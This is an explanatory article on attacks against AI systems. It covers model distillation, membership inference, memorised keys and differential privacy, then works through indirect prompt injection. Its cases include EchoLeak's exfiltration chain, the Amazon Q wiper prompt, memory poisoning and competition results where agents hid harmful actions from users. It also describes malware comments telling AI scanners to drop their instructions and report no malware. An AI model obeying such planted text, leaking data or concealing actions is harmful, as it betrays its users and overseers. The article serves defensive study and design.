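Developers often train a small LLM on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. It transfers abilities without revealing weights, so it works even on models far too large for anyone to calculate their weights from their answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but some now accuse competitors of distilling them without permission.

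Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It claimed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model worked examples to learn from. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but the post doesn't include those records.

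In June 2026, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an industry expert who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper.

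US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China called the claims "unfounded accusations", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the campaign's core to Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation. Unnamed sources also claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical records confirm this.

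Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also cites distillation as a reason for export controls on chips. Their claims may still be true, but outsiders can't check them. Even if every account was fraudulent, the figures would measure how much text the companies collected, not how much it improved their models.

### What the defences cost legitimate users

The simplest defence is to give coarser answers. A service that rounds its confidence to two decimal places shows 0.99 for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the total behind it could be between 4.2 and 5.3. But an answer of 0.50 still places the total between −0.02 and 0.02, so an attacker can get around the rounding by choosing borderline inputs. Returning only verdicts is more effective, but it also prevents customers from setting their own thresholds or checking the most doubtful cases first. Proofpoint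 says its customers mainly used the headers to see scores in other systems. Developers who adjusted token scores for legitimate reasons are also affected when an LLM provider restricts that feature.

Query limits slow an attacker down. At 1,000 queries a day, the 54,100 needed for the small neural network would take one account 55 days, but an attacker with 55 accounts could finish in a day. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number many genuine users would exceed. A strict limit would mostly inconvenience heavy users, such as a company scanning a million files.

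A provider can look for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt or a shared payment method, instead of counting queries. Anthropic uses this approach. According to IBTimes UK, the company claims that early evidence showed a fall of about 90% to 99% in the data attackers collected, with accounts often banned within two hours of a campaign's start.

Those figures don't show how many honest customers lost access. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches all the fraudulent ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would also flag about 10,000 honest accounts, or 29% of those flagged. To detect fraud, the provider has to inspect customers' queries, which some will regard as an intrusion. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because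 fraudsters often posed as these customers.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. A company can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

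### Who was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It often relies on the model's loss, which is usually lower on training examples than on new ones. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold.

Suppose a medical model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99 for one patient and 0.80 for another. The losses are −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 and −log 0.80 ≈ 0.22. An attacker using a loss threshold of 0.05 concludes that only the first patient's record was in the training data. If the training data came from a study of a rare disease, this reveals that the first patient has it.

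The first record might be an easy one that any model would classify with confidence. To check, an attacker can train shadow models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and see which group the target model resembles. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as resource-intensive and note that other attacks need only the model's predicted labels. A malware author could in principle use membership inference to check whether a vendor already has a copy of a private tool.

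### Passwords and keys in training text

An LLM can also memorise parts of its training text and repeat them word for word. This is especially dangerous in models trained on code, because programmers sometimes accidentally publish programs that contain passwords or access keys. An attacker can give the model code that usually comes before a key and collect many completions. Most of the keys in them will be invented, but membership inference can help pick out the memorised ones, which the attacker can then try on the service they unlock.

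Developers can test for memorisation by planting canaries, artificial examples that are easy to recognise. For instance, they might add an invented six-digit code to the training text and, after training, rank all 1,000,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigns them. If the model hasn't memorised the code, its rank will be about 500,000 on average. If the code ranks first, an attacker could find a real code in the same way.

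Eliminating memorisation may be impossible without making models worse. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman in which a model has to memorise some training labels to be nearly as accurate as possible. Developers can still remove passwords and keys from the text before training, and the owner of a published key can cancel it, which makes any memorised copy useless.

### Limiting what one record can reveal

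Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record. Let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

When *ε* is small, the results are almost equally likely with or without the record. This limits membership inference because, by Bayes' theorem, the model can raise an attacker's odds that the record was present by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. A common variant adds a small number *δ* to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

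The random noise that provides the protection also reduces accuracy. For a count, such as the number of computers infected with a certain program, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*.

| *ε* | Largest factor, *e*^*ε* | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts at 50% | Average error in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 19.61 | About 330 million | Over 99.9999% | 0.05 |

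An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 20,000, but it is half of a count of 20. Similarly, the usual training method limits each example's influence and adds noise to every parameter adjustment, so the model learns less from rare examples. A malware detector trained this way would probably do worst on families with only a few known samples.

Developers therefore often choose a large *ε*. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A value that large gives a very weak formal guarantee, but the actual protection may be better because the calculation assumes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the actual protection with practical attacks, including tests with canaries.

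Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction, since it protects the training records and not the model. It also gives less protection to information that occurs in several records. If *ε* is 1 for a single file, it is 10 for a password that programmers have copied into ten files, and the maximum factor by which the data can change the probability of any output rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

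## Instructions hidden in the data a language model reads

An attacker can carry out prompt injection with a single sentence of ordinary English if they can put it where an LLM will read it. Most of the attacks covered so far take technical work, such as finding the right edits to a file or sending thousands of queries.

Suppose a recruiter's software uses an LLM to score CVs against a job description. A candidate adds an instruction to approve the CV, written in white text on a white background. The recruiter can't see the instruction, but the LLM receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page, a calendar invitation or a program that an AI security scanner will inspect.

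In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system, as when a customer tries to trick a car dealer's chatbot into offering a huge discount. Direct and indirect injection can overlap. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a user may unknowingly copy malicious text from an attacker's website into a prompt. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for agents, because the victim is a user who has given the agent access to email, files or money.

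### Why the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

The software around an LLM keeps a list of messages and records whether each came from the developer, the user, the LLM or a tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software then joins the messages into one string of text for the LLM. The markers between messages are part of that string. Training can make an LLM less likely to follow instructions that come after a "tool" marker, but nothing prevents it from following them.

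Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a website as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The website sends the command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. If the command searches for a customer by name, the database only compares the text with names.

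In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. An LLM has no separate step that sets the instructions before it reads the data. It predicts each token from all the text so far, any of which can affect the prediction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

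The comparison holds for the cause, since both problems come from mixing trusted and untrusted text, but not for the repair. David C's conclusion is a judgement about current LLMs, not a proof about every possible design. It also applies only to the model, since ordinary code elsewhere in the product can still control what happens after the LLM produces its output.

He suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more permissions than the person asking it for something, and uses them on that person's behalf. For example, suppose a print service can read every file on a server. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so with its own permissions. Developers can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions. An email assistant is harder to fix because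 it acts for its user while reading text from strangers, and the LLM can't reliably distinguish the user's requests from the strangers'.

### EchoLeak, from incoming email to stolen data

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal company data by sending one email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account.

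Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching for material related to a question and adding the results to the LLM's prompt. The attacker therefore needed Copilot to retrieve the email when an employee asked about something else. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics, such as leave and hiring, and repeated the hidden request in each section. A question about any of these topics could then lead Copilot to retrieve part of the email.

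| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for prompt injections | The email was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| An employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents | No effective barrier between outside and internal text | The LLM could apply the outsider's request to the company's data |
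| Copilot writes an answer containing a web address with confidential data in it | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
| The employee's browser displays the answer and tries to load an image from that address | A browser rule that allows images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from outside addresses |
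| The employee reads the answer | References to the sources Copilot used | The email asked the reader never to refer to it |

The theft required no action from the employee because browsers load images automatically, whereas the employee would have had to click an ordinary link. The browser sent the request for the image to the Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the confidential data in the address.

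Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. The exploit was a researchers' demonstration, however, and Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used it.

Two of the five failures were conventional web flaws that had little to do with AI. One was a link filter that missed one way of writing a link, and the other was an approved service that fetched whatever address it received. Microsoft could repair both with standard fixes. The injection was harder to block. Ravia notes that the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to a person, which makes them difficult for any classifier to recognise.

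Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, calls EchoLeak an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent with no way to send data out can still do other damage, such as deleting files.

### An intruder's prompt in Amazon Q

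In July 2025 someone broke into the development process of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and added a malicious prompt to its extension for the code editor VS Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held an access token with more permissions than it needed. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

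SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) describes a prompt added to the extension to make the assistant wipe data. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all its versions. AWS found that the malicious code had reached users but couldn't run because of a syntax error. It withdrew the release, replaced the token and told users to update.

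This differs from indirect injection because the prompt came with the software, so a better boundary between instructions and data would not have stopped it. The failures were a token with too many permissions and a release that nobody checked properly. AWS also acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) that a researcher had demonstrated indirect injections against the same assistant. If a developer had the assistant open a malicious file, text in the file could make the assistant run commands without asking for confirmation.

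### False notes in an agent's memory

Some agents save notes to use in later conversations. If an injection makes an agent save a false note, the attack can continue after that conversation ends. For example, a web page might cause an assistant to record a new address for a company's accounts department. When the user asks the assistant weeks later to send that department an invoice, the web page is no longer in the prompt, and the note looks like something the assistant learned from the user.

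*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) cites two attacks that researchers have demonstrated. *AgentPoison* corrupts an agent's memory or the document collection it searches, and a later attack plants false memories through ordinary queries alone. The second is especially worrying when several people share one agent, because one user's message could affect another user's results.

Unlike the data poisoning covered earlier, memory poisoning does not change the model's parameters, so the owner can undo it by deleting the poisoned note. Finding that note is easier if the software recorded where each one came from.

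### Teaching the model to ignore strangers

Developers can try to make the LLM itself resist injections. One method is to train it on examples in which a document contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's, and reward it for following the user. Another is to mark outside text, for instance by putting it between labels, and tell the LLM to treat it only as information. David C says marking makes injections harder, but he warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

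Separate classifiers can also check text before the LLM reads it, but attackers can evade them as they evade other detectors. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train classifiers on.

All of these methods make an attack less likely to succeed, but none guarantees that it will fail. Attacks designed around a particular defence have defeated some defences that previously had a reported attack success rate of zero.

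### How often injections still work

The largest set of public results comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

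In each of the 41 scenarios, a participant controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. The participant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in most cases, give a final answer that hid the action from the user. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the participant used a marketing message to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an automated judge scored how well its answer hid it.

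The attackers had an advantage because they could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action the agent had to take, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. However, requiring the attack to work in a single turn made success harder, and including clumsy attempts by beginners lowered the overall success rate. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so their results may not match those of the same models in normal use.

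A rate of 0.5% per attempt also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance *a* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

With *a* = 0.005, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

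*INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, gives higher figures than the 3% from the competition, but the two aren't comparable because their tasks, attacks and scoring differ. Averaged across models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to an LLM judge and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. The models range from old ones such as GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4, so the average doesn't describe any current product. Injections also interfered with users' own tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 77.5% of them normally but 62.6% when the material contained an injection.

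Attackers can automate the search for wording that works. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, most recently in August. The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. Testing the model and software together is more useful to customers, because the software can stop an attack that gets past the model's own defences.

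### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The simplest design defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C recommends assuming that an attacker who reaches the LLM can use every tool connected to it. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer that while an LLM processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. This rule would have prevented Copilot from searching internal files while reading an outsider's email, but also from comparing a supplier's quote with the company's budget, which is the kind of job people buy such assistants to do.

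Another common defence is to ask the user to approve any risky action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an action is fairly easy at a computer, where the user can read a draft email before it goes out, but much harder through a voice assistant. Tired users may also approve requests without reading them, and even a careful user can miss data that an attacker has hidden in a draft as invisible characters.

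More ambitious designs restrict how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several.

| Design | How it works | What an injection in outside data can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | None of the LLM's choices |
| Plan, then execute | The LLM fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | What goes into those actions, such as the text of an email |
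| Map-reduce | A separate LLM reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One LLM has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The text that the second LLM produces |
| Code, then execute | The LLM writes a program that calls tools and uses other LLMs to process outside text | The data that passes through the program |

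Fixing the plan in advance resembles control-flow integrity, an older defence that keeps a program on its intended path even if an attacker corrupts its memory. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on this defence from 2005. A fixed plan protects the order of actions but not their contents. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can change what the boss receives.

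Willison proposed the dual-LLM design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged LLM has access to tools, and a quarantined LLM reads outside text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined LLM's output under a name such as VAR1. The privileged LLM can have the software email VAR1 to someone, but it never receives the contents, so instructions inside them can't affect its choices.

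CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, combines this separation with program code. The privileged LLM turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each piece of data came from. The interpreter can block a sensitive action or ask the user first, as TechSpot explains. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in the previous two and a half years.

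CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". In older security research, a capability is a token that identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. Capabilities solve the print-service problem because the employee would have to hand over a token for the payroll file and doesn't have one. CaMeL attaches comparable information to data. Each value has a record of its source and of who may receive it, and the interpreter checks that record before a tool uses the value.

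### An assistant that may not trust an address in an email

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control. Its labels follow an older theory, Denning's lattice model of secure information flow. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites that theory in applying information-flow control to agents. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft used information-flow control to build an agent called FIDES. The example below uses their method to enforce the rule that the assistant may read an email but may not send its contents to an address taken from that email.

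An employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to her manager. The email contains a hidden instruction to send its contents to an address given in the text.

1. The software labels the employee's request "trusted". The manager's address comes from the company directory, so it is trusted too.
2. The assistant fetches the email. The software labels the body "untrusted", stores it as VAR1 and shows the main LLM only the name.
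3. The main LLM asks a quarantined LLM to summarise VAR1. The software stores the summary as VAR2 and labels it "untrusted", because it came from untrusted text.
4. The main LLM asks to send VAR2 to the manager. The software checks that the request and the address are both trusted, and sends the email.

The quarantined LLM might follow the hidden instruction in step 3, but it has no tools, so it can only write text. If it puts the attacker's address in the summary, the address inherits the "untrusted" label, and the software refuses to use it as a recipient.

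An ordinary agent would have given its main LLM the whole email. If the software used labels but not variables, it would treat everything the LLM wrote afterwards as untrusted, and would have to block the legitimate message to the manager along with the malicious one. Hiding the email in a variable lets the software allow the legitimate message.

The rule about addresses doesn't prevent every leak. Suppose the employee next asks the assistant to reply to the supplier. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the company might reasonably label it "trusted". But another hidden instruction asks for the company's internal price list in the reply. To stop this, the software also records who may read each piece of data. If a text combines *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result:

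readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Staff and the supplier may read the supplier's email, but only staff may read the price list, so only staff may read a reply that draws on both. The software sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read it, so it blocks this reply to the supplier.

Even with both rules, an attacker can tamper with the summary the manager receives. The hidden text could make the quarantined LLM leave out a price increase or add a false request that the manager might act on. The labels control where information goes and which actions the assistant takes, but they don't ensure that the information is true.

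Labels can also help against poisoned memory. When a tool in FIDES writes data to storage, the software gives the stored data the labels of the data it came from. A false note from a web page would still count as untrusted weeks later, and the assistant couldn't use an address in it without breaking the rule.

### What strict designs give up

The same rule blocks a legitimate request to "send the form to the address in this email", because the software can't determine whether the address belongs to the tax office or to a thief. It could show the user the address to confirm, and would need to do so only in cases like this one.

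Costa and colleagues measured the overall loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Without any protection, a basic agent let 152 injections succeed. With the rules switched on, they counted no successful injections against either the basic agent or FIDES. The agents completed these shares of tasks when no attack was present:

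| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same rules. The unprotected agent completed 34 points more than FIDES, which also matters to a customer deciding whether to adopt it. Part of this gap came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. With o1, a reasoning model, the completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the gap may be smaller with newer models.

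The count of zero also depends on favourable choices. The benchmark's own scoring recorded 3 successful injections against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection, as they did with similar cases for other agents. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the types of data that the benchmark's attacks use. A company would have to decide which data to trust, and a wrong label could let an attack through.

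Better models can't recover all of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill, and injections exploit this same behavior. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as its designers intended.

It can allow some tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says. Suppose the user wants the assistant to add a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined LLM may answer only "yes" or "no", and the main LLM uses that answer to decide what to do. The attacker can make the answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into one word. *Language-Based Agent Control* loosens the dual design in another way. It lets the LLM that reads outside text call tools, but the labels restrict which calls that LLM can make afterwards.

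Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case because they normally look at the screen before deciding each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL by having the privileged LLM write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before any model looks at the screen. A quarantined model then reports what is on the screen, and the agent follows the branch that matches the report. An attacker could still try to steer the agent into the wrong branch, so the design adds checks that stop the task if they detect an attack.

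Strict designs are also slower and take more upkeep. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks and point out that using two LLMs requires many more calls. Checking ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds at the one to two seconds per call they quote for GPT-4. A large company would also have to write and maintain rules for hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose additions to CaMeL, but these drawbacks follow from the design.

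Information can leak even when every label is correct. If an agent fetches a web page once for each unit in a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits, even though the agent never sent it. FIDES's guarantee covers the data an agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from its choice of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap because an attacker may find efficient ways to encode data in an agent's actions. Costa and colleagues accepted the gap because closing it would, in effect, stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action once it had read something confidential.

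## Misleading AI tools that review code and malware

An LLM that screens files for malware reads attackers' work all the time, while an email assistant does so only occasionally. Security teams use LLMs for this screening because they can often explain what disguised code does, which fixed detection rules do badly. Software teams also use them to look for security flaws in new code before it goes into a product. In both jobs, the attacker writes part of what the LLM reads and can add text meant to change its verdict or prevent one.

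### From submitted file to verdict

A typical malware-screening system works in five steps:

1. Someone submits a file, such as a package for a public software library or a script for a hosting company to run.
2. The system prepares the file. It may unpack it, remove the comments (notes that the computer ignores when it runs the program) or cut the text to fit the LLM's context window, which is the most text the LLM can take in at once.
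3. The system sends the LLM instructions to act as a malware analyst, followed by the text of the file.
4. The LLM writes an answer. Its provider may also run a guardrail, a separate filter that replaces the answer with a refusal if the input or output looks dangerous.
5. The system finds the verdict in the answer and blocks the file, releases it or passes it to a person.

In code review, the LLM usually receives a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program with a description of its purpose. The LLM then recommends accepting or rejecting the change.

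An attacker can try to get malicious code past an AI reviewer by making the file too long for the model's context window, adding text that vouches for the code, or provoking a refusal. A refusal helps the attacker only if the system then releases the file.

### Three attempts found in the wild

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a malicious program that its author had apparently named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in the program that told any AI reading it to drop its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. The malware looked unfinished, since it printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research expected later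 attempts to be more numerous and more skilful.

Cloudflare runs small programs, called Workers, for its customers. Its threat team had noticed a surge in scripts that used Workers to relay VPN and proxy traffic. In March 2026, during routine analysis, the team found that one of these scripts contained thousands of lines of comments headed "Notice to AI", which told automated reviewers in several languages that the code was harmless (Cloudflare, 2026).

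The third attempt came in June 2026 with malware called Hades, which spread through PyPI, the public library of Python packages. SecurityWeek dates its second wave on PyPI to 8 June. The malware stole passwords, cloud keys and access tokens from developers' computers and from the systems that build their software. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, by the software security company Socket, the malicious file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text likely to break an LLM's safety rules. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, says the text was about nuclear and biological weapons. Socket counted 471 malicious package files in the wider campaign.

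### When a refusal counts as a pass

The Skynet and "Notice to AI" texts were written to get a clean verdict from the LLM, but the Hades text only had to stop it from giving any verdict. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) tested a sample from the same campaign on several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every set-up he tried. Gemini's guardrail blocked it when he called the model from a program, but the Gemini chatbot detected the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out the planted text and the disguised code.

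In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis before the guardrail replaced it with a refusal, so a more capable model would not have solved the problem. Moving the text to the end of the file would not have helped a scanner that submits whole files either, because the guardrail assesses the entire input together.

The refusal becomes a security failure in the last step if the system treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen recommends sending refused files to static analysis (software that examines code without running it), a sandbox or a person. He also suggests treating the planted text as evidence, because developers of legitimate software have little reason to include text designed to manipulate an analyser.

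Neither Cohen nor Socket names a company whose scanner let the malware through because of the text. Both point out that conventional checks still work on the malware. In Cohen's sample, a package that supposedly contained only type definitions ran a program during installation, and that program decoded and executed a long, disguised string. A fixed rule can detect this without an LLM.

Holding every refused file lets attackers create work for analysts by submitting thousands of files that provoke refusals. An automatic second check can handle most of these files.

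### What Cloudflare measured

After its find, Cloudflare studied whether such notices work. An early test on short extracts of code suggested they mostly backfired. The main study used 100 complete scripts that the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half for phishing and a third for proxy traffic. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments, or lures, at random points in each script and asked seven unnamed models for a verdict.

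The study reports 18,400 calls on 23 versions of each script. Seven models would account for only 16,100 of those calls, while eight would account for all of them. The study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

| Share of the file taken up by lures | Valid answers | Scripts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 97.9% |
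| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that lures work best when they make up under 1% of a file, and that larger shares expose the attacker. But these rows compare different scripts. Adding 10 KB of lures (20 in total) to a 10 KB script makes them half of the file, while adding them to a 3 MB script makes them only 0.3%. Large scripts therefore stay in the "under 1%" row as the number of lures grows, while small ones soon leave it. The models missed most of the large scripts even without lures.

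A fairer test compares scripts of similar size with and without lures, and the same study includes the figures for it.

| Script size | Scripts | Detected with no lures | With 1 lure | With 20 lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
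| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% with no lures, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. The largest scripts became slightly harder to detect, but the overall rate did not fall by 14 points.

The mix of sizes could produce that fall by itself. Without lures, the models caught 17.6% of scripts over 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. If lures had no effect at all, and scripts over 3 MB made up a share *m* of a group, the rate would be

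detection = 0.176*m* + 0.910(1 − *m*)

In the whole collection *m* is 0.33, which gives a detection rate of 66.8%. If *m* rises to about 0.51, detection drops to 53.3%. This explanation is unconfirmed because Cloudflare doesn't give the mix of sizes in each row of its first table, but it fits the second table much better than the idea that subtle lures are powerful. The near-perfect detection rates for scripts that are more than 25% lures probably have a similar cause. Lures can more easily fill a quarter of a small script than of a large one, and the models already caught 94% to 100% of scripts under 500 KB.

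Size can't explain every result. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without lures and 67% of the same scripts with 20 lures. Another fell from 72% to 67%, while the other five stayed the same or improved. With 1,000 lures, those five all did better than with none, but two of the most advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals, which leaves the system without a verdict, as in the Hades case.

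### Long files and missing harmless ones

File size made far more difference than any number of lures. The models' context windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so every model processed only part of any script larger than 3 MB. The malicious code was probably sometimes in the part the system had cut off. Cloudflare also reports that models overlooked malicious code that did fit when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

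An attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing anything about LLMs, by bundling a script with a large, legitimate library. A system could hold any file that the LLM has only partly read, or examine it in sections. Cloudflare recommends prioritizing the script's own working code over standard library code.

All 100 scripts were malicious, so the study could not measure false alarms. A model that answered "malicious" every time would have scored 100%. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested for false alarms by giving six models 250 files in which developers had fixed security flaws, alongside 247 files with known flaws. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the flawed files but also 96.8% of the repaired ones. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the flawed files and 88.0% of the repaired ones.

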